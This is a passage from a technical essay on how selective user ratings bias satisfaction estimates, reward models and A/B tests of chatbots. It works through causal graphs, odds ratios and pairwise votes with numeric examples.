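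- **Missing completely at random:** the indicator is independent of everything else. Some students accidentally lose their questionnaires.
- **Missing at random:** the indicator may depend on fully recorded variables, but given those, it is independent of the missing values and of anything unrecorded. Older teenagers refuse to answer, and the school knows everyone's age.
- **Missing not at random:** all other cases. Obese students are embarrassed and leave the question blank.

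The second name is misleading, since the older teenagers' answers are not missing by chance. Mohan and Pearl also doubt that the categories are still worth using. An analyst needs a graph of why values are missing to place a dataset in a category, and can use the same graph to check directly whether the quantity of interest is recoverable.

We can't determine this graph from the log, because ratings are missing completely at random in World 2 and not at random in World 1, yet both worlds produce the same log. Mohan and Pearl show that some tests of whether values are missing at random are possible when at least two variables have gaps, but none are possible when only one does. So if only satisfaction has gaps, no test can refute the claim that ratings are missing at random. Mohan and Pearl conclude that no algorithm can decide from the data alone whether a quantity is recoverable.

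The "full law" is the joint distribution of all the variables and their indicators. *Full Law Identification In Graphical Models Of Missing Data* (2020) proves that data with gaps determine it if no variable points to its own indicator and the graph contains no "colluder", an indicator with arrows from both another variable and that variable's indicator. The proof assumes that the graph has no unrecorded common causes and that every relevant combination can occur. If only satisfaction has gaps in a log, there is a single indicator and so no colluder. Under these assumptions, the log then determines the full law if there is no arrow from R to S.

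*Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) notes that the distribution of the variables themselves may be identifiable even when the full law is not. This can matter if, for example, the log also lacks the country of some users. If only satisfaction has gaps, either both distributions are identifiable or neither is, because subtracting the rated conversations from all conversations leaves the unrated ones.

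### Six reasons to rate

The six graphs below differ only in which variables point to S. In all of them, the prompt influences the response, and both influence satisfaction. User traits influence the prompt and satisfaction. The model receives only the prompt, so nothing else points to A. Each verdict is about whether P(r | x, a) can be recovered without assumptions beyond the graph.

| What influences rating | Arrows into S | Path between R and S that X and A leave open | From rated conversations alone | From the whole log |
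|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random solicitation | None | None | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| The response only | A → S | None | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Recorded traits that also shape taste | C → S | R ← C → S | Not recoverable | Recoverable with the formula |
| The same traits, unrecorded | U → S | R ← U → S | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |
| The response and unrecorded traits | A → S ← U | R ← U → S | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |
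| Satisfaction itself | R → S | R → S | Not recoverable | Not recoverable, except with a shadow variable |

**Random solicitation.** Suppose a pop-up asks 1% of users, chosen at random, whether they liked the answer, and all of them reply. Nothing in the graph points to S, so no path reaches it, and ratings are missing completely at random. The share of positive replies is then an unbiased estimate for all users. But if a third of those asked close the pop-up, S = 1 means "was asked and replied", and whatever makes people close it now points to S. The operator also has to keep ordinary thumbs ratings out of the sample, because users choose whether to give them.

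Suppose whether an answer gets rated depends only on the answer itself, with some kinds attracting more ratings than others. The path R ← A → S is a fork, and conditioning on A closes it. The path R ← X → A → S also runs through A, so it is closed too. Adding an arrow from the prompt X to S would also be harmless, because the analyst conditions on X as well.

Each response's approval rate is therefore correct, but the overall approval rate may not be. Suppose half of the answers contain code, satisfy 60% of users and get ratings 6% of the time. The other half satisfy 90% and get ratings 1% of the time. Overall approval among raters is 64%, although 75% of users are satisfied. To calculate the average from the separate rates, the operator needs to know how common each kind of answer is, which can only be found from the whole log.

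**Recorded traits that also shape taste.** This is the subscription example. The fork R ← C → S stays open when the analyst conditions on only the prompt and response, so the test on rated conversations alone fails. Adding C closes the fork. Since the log contains C for everyone, the ratings are missing at random and the formula applies. The method also needs overlap. If free users never rate, the analyst cannot estimate their 80%.

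**If the log doesn't record these traits, nothing can close the fork.** World 1 can then arise without an arrow from satisfaction to rating. Suppose 20% of users are grumblers who dislike every answer and rate 8% of the time, while the other 80% like every answer and rate 1% of the time. The log shows 0.8% thumbs up and 1.6% thumbs down, the same as in World 2. Both worlds fit this graph and match on the unrated conversations too, so we can't recover satisfaction even from the whole log.

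The test can fail even if no single trait affects both satisfaction and whether people rate. Bareinboim and colleagues include a graph in which two separate causes affect the treatment, and two causes can similarly affect the prompt. Suppose experts and conscientious people both write detailed prompts. Experts are harder to please, and conscientious people are more likely to rate. Among people who sent a detailed prompt, those who aren't conscientious are more likely to be experts, because expertise is another reason to write one. The people who rate these answers therefore include too few experts, and measured approval is too high.

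In the graph, the prompt is a collider between the two traits, so conditioning on it opens the path between them. Leaving the prompt out doesn't help, because the prompt also affects satisfaction directly, which leaves a different path open from satisfaction through the prompt and conscientiousness to rating. The unrated conversations don't help either. Mohan and Pearl prove that a conditional probability is not recoverable if the missing variable and its indicator are joined by a path where unrecorded common causes link the variables and every recorded variable in between is a collider that the analyst conditions on.

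**The response and unrecorded traits.** Conditioning on A closes the path R ← A → S, but R ← U → S remains open, so the result is the same as for unrecorded traits alone. Comparisons between responses are less reliable, though. If only traits influence whether a user rates, the same mix of people rates each response to a given prompt, so a comparison between two responses is at least correct for that mix. If the response also influences whether a user rates, the mix can change from one response to the next.

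Suppose half of the users are patient and half are impatient. Patient users are satisfied 90% of the time and impatient users 50% of the time, whether the answer is short or long, so both kinds of answer satisfy 70% of users. Patient users rate 4% of the answers they get, short or long. Impatient users rate 4% of short answers but only 1% of long ones, because they often leave before reaching the buttons. Among rated answers, 70% of the short ones and 82% of the long ones get approval. This 12-point gap arises entirely because impatient users rate fewer of the long answers. In the graph, S is a collider on the path A → S ← U → R, and looking only at rated answers opens that path.

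If satisfaction itself affects whether a user leaves a rating, the graph has a direct arrow from R to S. No recorded variable can block that arrow, because nothing lies between R and S. Hünermund and Bareinboim note that such an arrow always rules out recovery from selected data unless the analyst makes stronger assumptions. Worlds 1 and 2 show that the whole log isn't enough either, although this kind of selection can leave the odds ratio between two responses unchanged.

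An exception is possible if the log contains a shadow variable, one that is related to satisfaction and connected to rating only through satisfaction. The response itself qualifies if it affects rating only through satisfaction and no unrecorded trait influences both satisfaction and rating. The shadow variable must also vary enough with satisfaction, a condition that *Full Law Identification under Missing Data with Categorical Variables* (2024) calls "completeness".

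Satisfaction may also affect rating through a variable that the log records. For example, a chatbot might show a feedback form whenever someone asks it to regenerate an answer. Dissatisfied people regenerate more often, so they see the form and give ratings more often. *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery* (Ceriscioli, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) calls this mediated self-masking, because a variable causes its own missingness through other variables. It uses self-masking for the case where the variable does so directly. If satisfaction affects rating only through the request to regenerate, conditioning on that request closes the path, and the analyst can use it as C in the formula.

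| | Regenerated | Did not regenerate | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 6,300 | 7,000 |
| Dissatisfied users | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Share who rate | 40% | 2% | 11.5% |
| Thumbs up | 280 | 126 | 406 |
| Thumbs down | 720 | 24 | 744 |
| Approval among raters | 28% | 84% | 35% |

Raw approval is 35%. Weighting the two groups by their share of all conversations gives 0.25 × 28% + 0.75 × 84% = 70%, the true figure. The correction would fail if annoyed people were also more likely than others to fill in the form once they saw it, because that would restore the direct arrow.

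### How much a failed test matters

The test gives only a yes or a no. A graph with a very weak arrow from satisfaction to rating fails just as one with a strong arrow does, even though the error may be too small to matter. If 75% of users are satisfied and dissatisfied users are only 10% likelier to rate, approval among raters is 73%, which is close enough for many purposes.

The theorem's proof supports the objection. When satisfaction affects selection through a chain of variables, the difference between the models that Bareinboim and colleagues construct shrinks by a factor of about five with each added variable. With four variables in between, the difference is well below one percentage point. The target still counts as not recoverable, because the difference is never exactly zero.

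Simulations also show that an estimate can be accurate when the test fails. Zhang and colleagues tried multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several predicted values and combines the results. Carefully chosen versions came close to the true effect in most of their graphs, including some in which the effect is not recoverable. The main exception was when the outcome influenced whether it was missing, as happens in a chat log if satisfaction affects whether users leave a rating.

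A failed test doesn't prove that the error is large, but an operator can't use the log to show that it is small. The raw approval rate is exactly right in World 2 and 47 points too low in World 1. Anyone who says the error is negligible is making a claim about how people rate, and needs evidence from outside the log.

The error can also grow quickly. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated ratings for a system that satisfied 62.5% of users, and varied how often users gave ratings by topic. For each topic, they randomly chose how many times more likely dissatisfied users were to give a rating than satisfied ones, from 1 up to a set maximum.

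| Maximum ratio | Error of the raw approval rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points |
| 3 | 18 points |
| 10 | 36 points |
| 30 | 43 points |

With a maximum ratio of 3, the sampling method puts about half of the topics below 1.7, yet the raw rate was still off by 18 points. Before ignoring a direct arrow from satisfaction to rating, an operator would need good evidence that dissatisfied users are barely more likely to rate than satisfied ones.

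The open path also shows what evidence to look for. If the problem is an unrecorded trait, recording it or a good substitute would help. If satisfaction directly affects rating, recording more traits won't close the path, so the operator needs to learn how rating rates differ between satisfied and dissatisfied users.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee a small error either, because the theorem assumes unlimited data. In the subscription example, the standard error is about 2.8 points for the raw approval rate of 65% and about 3.6 points for the corrected rate of 75%. The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier, mainly because the 75 free users who left a rating get three quarters of the weight.

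## What selection leaves intact in log-odds and pairwise votes

When satisfaction affects who rates, the true approval rate cannot be recovered, but a comparison between two responses may still be correct if the analyst uses odds rather than percentages.

### A constant shift

The odds of satisfaction are the number of satisfied users per dissatisfied user. If 80% of users are satisfied, the odds are 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are 0 when half the users are satisfied.

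Suppose that whether someone rates depends on satisfaction alone. Satisfied users rate with probability s₁ and dissatisfied users with probability s₀, whichever response they received. If a share p of users are satisfied with a response, then a share p × s₁ press thumbs-up and a share (1 − p) × s₀ press thumbs-down. Dividing the first share by the second gives

odds among raters = p/(1 − p) × s₁/s₀,

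and taking logarithms gives

log-odds among raters = true log-odds + log(s₁/s₀).

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when we subtract one response's log-odds from another's. It equals −log κ, where κ = s₀/s₁ is the rating-rate ratio, or how many times as likely a dissatisfied user is to rate as a satisfied one.

For example, suppose 10,000 users receive each of two responses, and satisfied users rate 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 8%, so κ is 8.

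| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80% | 60% |
| True odds | 4 | 1.5 |
| Thumbs up | 80 | 60 |
| Thumbs down | 160 | 320 |
| Approval among raters | 33.3% | 15.8% |
| Odds among raters | 0.5 | 0.1875 |

Both approval rates are badly wrong, but the odds ratio (the odds for a divided by the odds for b) is 2.67 both among all users and among raters. In log-odds, a leads by 0.98 in both groups.

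Selection does not preserve differences in percentage points. In this example the gap shrinks only slightly, from 20 points to 17.5. But if the responses satisfied 99% and 95% of users, the same rating behaviour would produce approval rates of 92.5% and 70.4%, widening the gap from 4 points to 22.

Epidemiologists have relied on this property since the 1950s. In a case-control study, they recruit people who have a disease and a comparison group of people who don't, so the share of sick people in the study doesn't reflect the share in the population. The odds ratio between an exposure and the disease still matches the population's, because recruitment depends on the disease and not on the exposure. A chat log in which unhappy users are eight times as likely to rate has the same structure, with dissatisfaction in place of disease.

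### The graphical condition

*Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the causal graph for recovering the odds ratio from selected data. When there are no extra variables to adjust for, either of two independences is enough. The first, which the test for averages also requires, is that whether a user rates is independent of their satisfaction, given the prompt and the response. The second is that whether a user rates is independent of the response, given the prompt and their satisfaction.

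The second independence helps because the odds ratio is symmetric. In the table above it equals (80 × 320)/(160 × 60), and it stays the same if we swap the roles of response and satisfaction. So we can also read it as a comparison of which responses the satisfied and dissatisfied raters had received. If rating depends only on satisfaction, the satisfied raters are a fair sample of satisfied users, and the dissatisfied raters of dissatisfied users. In the graph A → R → S, filtering on R blocks the path from A to S. We can therefore recover the odds ratio from the ratings in this graph, but not the share of satisfied users.

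Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010), in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling*, prove a related result for outcomes that need not be binary, such as star ratings. If either independence holds, responses and satisfaction are unrelated among raters exactly when they are unrelated among all users. An operator can therefore test whether the choice of response makes any difference to satisfaction, even if the size of the difference cannot be estimated.

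Sometimes the analyst must hold another variable fixed. Bareinboim and Pearl (2011) discuss studies that overestimated the effect of oestrogen on endometrial cancer. Oestrogen can cause bleeding, and women who notice bleeding are more likely to see a doctor, so the studies contained too many oestrogen users. In their graph, comparing women with the same bleeding status removes the bias. A similar problem arises when a chatbot shows a feedback form more often after some responses than others. If the form's appearance depends only on the response, the operator can compare ratings from conversations where it appeared.

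The odds ratio can also survive when both the response and satisfaction influence rating, although the graph A → S ← R fails both independence tests. According to Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, it survives if the chance of having a complete record is a product of two factors, one that doesn't depend on the outcome and one that doesn't depend on the exposure. For a chat log, this means

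P(S = 1 | x, a, r) = s(x, a) × t(x, r).

Suppose response b is so long that half of its readers never reach the buttons, whether they are satisfied or not. It then gets 30 thumbs up and 160 thumbs down instead of 60 and 320, and the odds ratio is still 2.67. The odds ratio is preserved only if κ stays constant. A causal graph can't express that assumption, because its arrows don't show how two influences combine.

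### What a reward model learns

A reward model fitted to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings usually produces a score, the predicted log-odds of approval, and converts it into a probability. If κ is the same for every response, a model fitted to the raters learns scores that are all too low by log κ, but the differences between them are correct. If κ varies only between prompts, the model can still compare two responses to the same prompt correctly, because both scores are off by the same amount.

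Such an error can be harmless in policy optimisation too. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change which responses training favours, even with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The developer has to use the score itself as the reward, though, because selection changes the gaps between predicted probabilities of approval, as in the example where a 4-point gap became 22 points. The odds ratio alone also doesn't determine how many more people a better response would satisfy. A ratio of 2.67 fits satisfaction rates of 80% and 60%, but also 99% and 97.4%.

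This cancellation doesn't occur with hearts and copies, because they have no negative counterpart. If 1% of satisfied users leave a heart, responses that satisfy 80% and 60% of users receive hearts 0.8% and 0.6% of the time. A model trained to predict whether a response gets a heart learns an odds ratio of about 1.34, while the odds ratio for satisfaction is 2.67. If satisfied readers of the worse response left hearts twice as often, it would receive them 1.2% of the time and rank above the better one. With thumbs, a factor that doubles both kinds of rating would cancel.

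### When the shift differs between responses

If κ differs between two responses, the observed odds ratio is off by a factor equal to the ratio of their κ values. In the earlier example of a warm request for feedback, the two styles satisfied the same number of users, but κ was 4 for the plain style and 1 for the warm one, so the odds of a thumbs-up looked four times as high for the warm style. The error can also hide a real difference. If response a satisfies 80% of users and has a κ of 8, and response b satisfies 60% and has a κ of 3, both get 33.3% approval.

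One reason to expect κ to vary is that dissatisfaction comes in degrees. Users are probably more likely to rate code that deletes their files than a slightly dull summary, though they would answer "dissatisfied" in both cases if asked. So even if only strength of feeling affects whether users rate, κ is higher for a response whose failures are severe than for one whose failures are mild.

Cornish, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome*, using depression, which varies in severity but which researchers often record as a yes or no. They simulated the link between mothers' smoking in pregnancy and their children's depression, with a true odds ratio of 1.50. When the chance of a missing record depended only on severity, the error was small unless that dependence was strong. When the dependence also differed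 between the children of smokers and non-smokers, the error in the log odds ratio grew from 7% with a fifth of the outcomes missing to 34% with four fifths missing. Chat logs typically lack a far larger share of their ratings, so the small errors in the mildest simulations offer little reassurance.

### Pooling hidden groups

An odds ratio for a mixed population can be hard to interpret even when κ is constant. Suppose half of the users are easygoing, half are demanding, and the log doesn't record each user's type.

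| | Satisfied with a | Satisfied with b | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easygoing users | 90% | 60% | 6 |
| Demanding users | 60% | 20% | 6 |
| All users | 75% | 40% | 4.5 |
| Raters, if demanding users rate five times as often | 65% | 26.7% | 5.1 |

The third row involves no selection. The odds ratio is 6 in each group but 4.5 for all users, which no weighted average of 6 and 6 can give, even though the percentages for all users are averages of the two groups' percentages. Statisticians call this property noncollapsibility. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2016) provides weights that make the overall difference or ratio of percentages an average of the group values, and shows that no general weights exist for odds ratios. Pooling by itself moves the odds ratio toward 1 but never past it, as *Rothman diagrams*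 (2023) notes, so it can make a better response's advantage look smaller but can't make that response look worse than the other.

The last row adds selection. Demanding users now supply most of the ratings, and the odds ratio among raters is 5.1, which is wrong for the whole population and for each group. Making dissatisfied users in both groups eight times as likely to rate would lower both approval rates but leave the 5.1 unchanged. The error comes from the hidden trait, which affects both satisfaction and whether a user rates. Didelez and colleagues describe the same failure in case-control studies that match patients and controls by age. The odds ratio is valid if the analysis adjusts for age but generally invalid otherwise, even if age is unrelated to the exposure.

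If the log recorded the trait, the operator could recover the odds ratio of 6 within each group. But the operator couldn't calculate the pooled figure of 4.5 from those two ratios alone, because it also depends on how satisfied each group is.

Selection is less likely to change which of two responses ranks higher than to change the size of the gap between them. If response a satisfies more people than response b in every group, and the response doesn't affect whether users rate it, then a gets more thumbs up and fewer thumbs down from each group, so it also ranks higher in the pooled log. When the groups disagree, the ranking can reverse. Suppose 80% of users are novices, of whom 80% like a and 60% like b, and the other 20% are experts, of whom 40% like a and 80% like b. Among all users, 72% like a and 64% like b. If experts rate nine times as often as novices, 52% of raters like a and 74%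 like b.

### Optional pairwise votes

A pairwise vote asks directly which of two responses is better, but users can decline to answer. Let q be the share of users who prefer a to b, v(a) the chance that someone who prefers a votes, and v(b) the chance that someone who prefers b votes. Then

a's share of the vote = q × v(a) / [q × v(a) + (1 − q) × v(b)].

Unless everyone prefers the same response, this equals q only if v(a) and v(b) are the same. The chance of voting can be tiny and can vary between pairs, as long as it doesn't depend on which response the user prefers.

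This condition can easily fail when people with strong preferences vote more often. Suppose 70% of users mildly prefer a and vote 1% of the time, while 30% strongly prefer b and vote 5% of the time. Of 10,000 users, 70 vote for a and 150 vote for b, so a gets 32% of the votes even though 70% of users prefer it. If instead the majority felt strongly and the minority mildly, a would get 350 votes to 30, or 92%.

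With thumbs feedback, a constant shift cancels when the analyst subtracts one response's log-odds from another's. A pairwise vote is already a comparison, so there is no second log-odds to subtract, and the whole error, log(v(a)/v(b)), goes into the estimated difference in reward. In the 70–30 example, a Bradley-Terry model should put response a 0.85 ahead of b but instead puts it 0.76 behind.

A model can fit the votes well and still have this error. Suppose true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and each response has its own voting rate among the people who prefer it, whatever the alternative. The votes then fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly, but each response's score is off by the logarithm of its voting rate. If two responses are equally good but people who prefer the first vote twice as often as people who prefer the second, the first wins 67% of the votes.

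The 32% could also arise if nobody felt strongly. Perhaps the 30% are professionals who prefer b and vote on 5% of the pairs they see, while everyone else prefers a and votes on 1%. Within each group, voting has nothing to do with preference, but in the pooled data people who prefer b vote more often. In this case, recording users' professions would solve the problem.

A reward model would average over such differences even if everyone voted. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, the average chance that a response beats the alternatives. The Borda count doesn't measure how much people care. In their example, a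 college admissions chatbot learns to give less information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, because most of its users come from richer families and prefer other content. Poorer students lose much more from this than the majority gains.

Optional voting could help here because people with more at stake may vote more often, but only if voting rates rise in proportion to the stakes. If the minority in the 70–30 example cared five times as much as the majority, the votes would then favour the response with the higher average benefit. However, voting also depends on free time, habit and confidence, and students who have never heard of Pell Grants have little reason to vote for an answer that mentions them.

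Public voting sites provide little data for separating these explanations. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a January 2024 data set with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, which is too few to learn much about any one person's tastes. It also points out that a single Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement between users as noise around a shared ranking. The French site compar:IA fits such a model to its votes and to reactions to individual messages, and Termignon and colleagues have no demographic data to reweight its users. The site rewards voters by revealing the models' names, which may reduce the bias because curiosity gives people a reason to vote whichever answer they prefer.

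## From satisfaction estimates to the effect of a policy change

An operator who wants to know how replacing model π with a new model π′ would affect user satisfaction needs Δ = V(π′) − V(π), the change in average satisfaction among all users. Even a correct ranking of two responses to one prompt isn't enough to determine Δ, because the new model changes the responses to every prompt and some users gain more from the change than others. Operators commonly estimate Δ either by predicting V(π′) from ratings of the old model's responses, which is called off-policy evaluation, or by running an A/B test and comparing the ratings that the two models receive.

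### What the log has to supply

The value of the new policy is

V(π′) = Σ P(x, u) · π′(a | x) · P(R = 1 | x, a, u).

The operator knows the middle factor, since anyone who has the new model can run it on any prompt. The other two factors involve user traits, and the log records only some of those. Let C stand for the recorded traits, and let R(a) be the verdict a user would give if shown response a, whatever response they really got. The new model sees only the prompt, so its choice of response can't depend on the unrecorded traits. We can therefore average over them:

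V(π′) = Σ P(x, c) · π′(a | x) · P(R(a) = 1 | x, c).

The operator can use all conversations, rated or not, to find how common each combination of prompt and recorded traits is, but needs three assumptions to get the last factor from ratings.

Responses must be unconfounded with users, meaning that among people with the same prompt and recorded traits, those who received response a would be as likely to be satisfied with it as those who received something else. Then P(R(a) = 1 | x, c) equals P(R = 1 | x, a, c), the satisfaction rate among those who received a. The condition holds if the old model also saw only the prompt, or if the operator assigned models at random. It can fail if some users choose a stronger model and the log doesn't record how they differ from other users.

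Selection must also be separable, meaning that X, A and C together d-separate satisfaction from rating. The operator can then replace P(R = 1 | x, a, c) with the approval rate among raters, P(R = 1 | x, a, c, S = 1). Conditioning on the prompt and the response alone is often not enough. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, study decisions made in several steps, as in a long conversation. They point out that if the chance of seeing a reward depends on the reward itself, bias remains even after conditioning on every state and action.

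Finally, there must be overlap, meaning that every combination of prompt, traits and response the new policy would produce must also occur under the old one and be rated by someone. Suppose the old model answered with a table in one conversation in a thousand, and users rate 0.5% of such answers. A million conversations then contain five ratings of tables, which is very little evidence if the new model uses tables half the time.

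With all three assumptions in place, the value becomes

V(π′) = Σ P(x, c) · π′(a | x) · P(R = 1 | x, a, c, S = 1),

and the operator can estimate every term.

The traits in C exist before the user sees a response. A later event, such as a request to regenerate the answer, can also close the path between satisfaction and rating, but a new policy may change how often that event happens. The formula Hafer and Marx derive for selection and confounding together therefore averages over earlier variables using their shares among all cases, and over later variables using their shares among cases that received the treatment in question.

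Using a pooled regeneration rate can hide a large difference in satisfaction between two responses. Suppose that, for either response, 28% of users who regenerate are satisfied and 84% of users who don't regenerate are satisfied. If 25% of users regenerate after the first response and 50% after the second, then 70% are satisfied with the first and 56% with the second. An analyst who used the pooled rate of 37.5% for both would estimate 63% satisfaction for each and miss the 14-point difference.

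### The condition for causal effects

Bareinboim and Tian (2015), in *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias*, asked which causal effects an analyst can recover from the selected cases alone when confounding may also be present. Their test applies to graphs in which every variable is recorded, apart from the selection indicator's own random noise. It removes the treatment from the graph and lists the outcome and everything that still influences it, directly or indirectly. The effect is recoverable if and only if nothing on that list influences selection in the original graph. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) restates this condition as two sets of ancestors having no variables in common, and all three of its example graphs violate it.

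In a chat log with a fixed prompt, the treatment is the response, and the list consists of satisfaction and the user traits that affect it. The conclusions for rated conversations are therefore the same as in the six graphs above. The effect is not recoverable if satisfaction, or a trait that affects it, influences who rates. A trait that doesn't affect satisfaction, such as using a laptop instead of a phone, can influence who rates without preventing recovery.

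The proof of the "if" half breaks the effect into factors, each the probability of one variable on the list given its direct causes. By the 2014 theorem on conditional probabilities, selection leaves a factor undistorted exactly when its variable is not an ancestor of S. If a recorded trait influences both the outcome and selection, as in one of Bareinboim and Tian's graphs, the only missing factor is how common the trait is, and data on silent users can provide it, as in the subscription example.

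If one valid formula for the effect can't be calculated from the selected sample, another might be. In another of their graphs, an analyst can remove confounding by adjusting either for two causes of the treatment or for a single cause of the outcome. Both adjustments give the same answer when there is no selection. But the analyst can calculate only the second from the selected sample, because selection distorts the distribution of the two causes of the treatment. With the theorem, the analyst doesn't have to search through all such formulas.

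Unrecorded common causes make the problem harder. Bareinboim and Tian's algorithm for this case groups variables linked by such causes. It calculates the groups that contain no ancestor of S, removes them, and repeats this on the rest until it reaches the target or fails because every remaining group contains an ancestor of S. In 2015 they had proved only that the algorithm's result is correct when it succeeds. Hünermund and Bareinboim report that later work proved the algorithm complete, so if it fails, no method can recover the effect from the selected data without further assumptions.

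### A randomised test that finds an effect where there is none

Random assignment removes confounding but leaves selection in place, because users decide whether to rate after they have read the answer.

Suppose an operator randomly shows 10,000 users a plain response and another 10,000 a warm one with the same content. Half of each group are novices and half are experts. Whichever response they see, 90% of novices and 40% of experts are satisfied. The warm tone changes only who rates the response. Of the users who see the plain response, 1% of novices and 3% of experts rate it, perhaps because experts like to correct a dry answer. Of those who see the warm response, 3% of novices and 1% of experts rate it.

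| | Plain response | Warm response |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs from 5,000 novices | 45 up, 5 down | 135 up, 15 down |
| Thumbs from 5,000 experts | 60 up, 90 down | 20 up, 30 down |
| Novices' share of ratings | 25% | 75% |
| Approval among raters | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Satisfaction among all users | 65% | 65% |

The true effect is zero for every kind of user, but the test shows a gain of 25 points. The gain is more than five times its standard error of 4.6 points, so the warm response would be judged better under the usual significance test. The operator can't detect the problem from the response rate, since both versions get 200 ratings. Switching to odds doesn't help, because the odds ratio among raters is 3.1 instead of 1. If the log records who is an expert, the operator can reweight the two groups to their true shares. Without that record, the operator can't use the log to distinguish this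 case from a real improvement.

Now suppose that traits alone determine who rates, so that 1% of novices and 3% of experts rate regardless of which response they see. Approval among raters is then 52.5% for both responses. That is 12.5 points too low, but the difference between the responses is correctly zero because the same mix of people rates in both arms.

The same protection applies in any randomised test where the response changes nobody's satisfaction and affects the decision to rate only through satisfaction. The response then has no influence on who rates, so the two groups of raters will match apart from chance, even if angry users rate far more often than happy ones. A change that affects nobody's satisfaction can look like an improvement only if the response affects the decision to rate in some other way, such as through its tone, its length or a request for feedback.

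This protection holds only if the change has no effect on satisfaction within any group of users. Suppose a new response satisfies all novices instead of 90%, and 30% of experts instead of 40%. Average satisfaction stays at 65%. If experts rate three times as often as novices under both versions, approval among raters falls from 52.5% to 47.5%, because the experts, who are now less satisfied, submit most of the ratings.

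### A worse model with better ratings

Selection can also reverse the sign of an estimated effect. In this example, satisfaction affects whether users leave a rating, and the new model changes how strong that influence is.

| Per 10,000 users | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Satisfied users who rate | 1% | 2% |
| Dissatisfied users who rate | 8% | 2% |
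| Thumbs up | 80 | 140 |
| Thumbs down | 160 | 60 |
| Approval among raters | 33% | 70% |

The new model leaves a thousand more people dissatisfied, yet its approval more than doubles. Thumbs down fall by more than half, which would look like a large drop in complaints on a dashboard. This could happen if the model is soothing enough when it fails that disappointed users leave without rating it, and charming enough when it succeeds that satisfied users bother to give a thumbs up.

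The operator can't find the error from the counts alone, because they leave one number undetermined for each model, as Morandi and Viswanathan's equation-counting argument shows. The odds of a thumbs-up rise by a factor of 4.7, so the new model is better only if the rating-rate ratio κ fell by less than that factor. In fact κ fell by a factor of 8, from 8 for the old model to 1 for the new one, so the new model is worse. If κ had stayed the same, the counts would give the right sign, but the operator would have to assume this about people's rating habits with a model they have only just started using.

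### Why the effect among raters is no substitute

An operator might set aside silent users and ask only what the new model does for people who rate. This question seems more modest, and the operator can answer it directly with data from a randomised test, but the answer is hard to interpret.

Abouei, Mokhtarian and Kiyavash (2023), in *s-ID*, define the effect of a treatment in a sub-population by first setting the treatment for everybody and then looking at those who belong to the sub-population. If the treatment influences who belongs, each setting produces a different group of people. By this definition, the effect among raters in the novice-expert test is exactly the observed 25 points. It compares a group that is one quarter novices with a group that is three quarters novices, and no person in either group is better off. Abouei and colleagues also include a graph in which the treatment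 has no effect on the outcome in the whole population but has one in the sub-population.

Without randomisation, even this quantity may not be identifiable. According to their theorem, which assumes that every variable is recorded, the effect in a sub-population can be identified from that sub-population's data in two cases: when the treatment has no influence on membership, or when no open path connects treatment and outcome among members once the treatment's outgoing arrows are deleted. Their example is a ban on smoking in public places. Countries with older populations are more likely to adopt a ban and also have higher lung cancer rates. An analyst with data only from countries with young populations can work out what a ban does in those countries, because a ban doesn't change the population's age. But the effect in countries where many people smoke can't be identified from data on those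 countries alone, because a ban changes how many people smoke.

Applying the standard rules to the raters as if they were a whole population can also give the wrong answer. Abouei, Mokhtarian and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Effect Identification in a Sub-Population with Latent Variables*, give the example of a cholesterol drug. Income affects both who takes the drug and how people eat and exercise. In their graph, comparing takers with non-takers across the whole population gives the drug's effect on heart disease. In a region whose people differ from the whole population in lifestyle and genetic risk, the same comparison is biased because selecting the region creates a new link between drug and disease, and the analyst has to adjust for lifestyle.

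The effect of selection depends on whether it happens before or after treatment. In *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic*, He, Wang and Li (2025) consider a drug trial that admits severely ill patients with 70% probability and mildly ill ones with 30%. Patients enter before treatment, so randomisation within the trial gives a correct effect for its participants. Researchers can then reweight by severity to get the effect for all patients, as long as severity is the only link between admission and recovery. A panel of volunteers who agree in advance to rate every answer resembles this trial. Ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't, because users decide whether to give them after the treatment, when they have already seen the answer.

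The effect on a fixed group, such as people who would leave a rating whichever response they saw, would be meaningful. In the novice-expert test, that effect is zero. But each user sees only one response, so we can't tell from the log who belongs to that group.

The same problem can affect measures that don't involve ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie and colleagues) reports two measures of engagement from Meta's A/B tests of AI characters. Breadth is the average share of days on which the assigned users engage, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage at all. Randomisation protects breadth because it covers everyone assigned to the test. Depth covers only the users who engage, and a new model can change who they are. If 100 users send 20 messages each, and a new model keeps all of them at that rate while attracting 20 more who send 5 each, depth falls from 20 messages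 to 17.5 although nobody writes less.

### Confounding and overlap in a reward model

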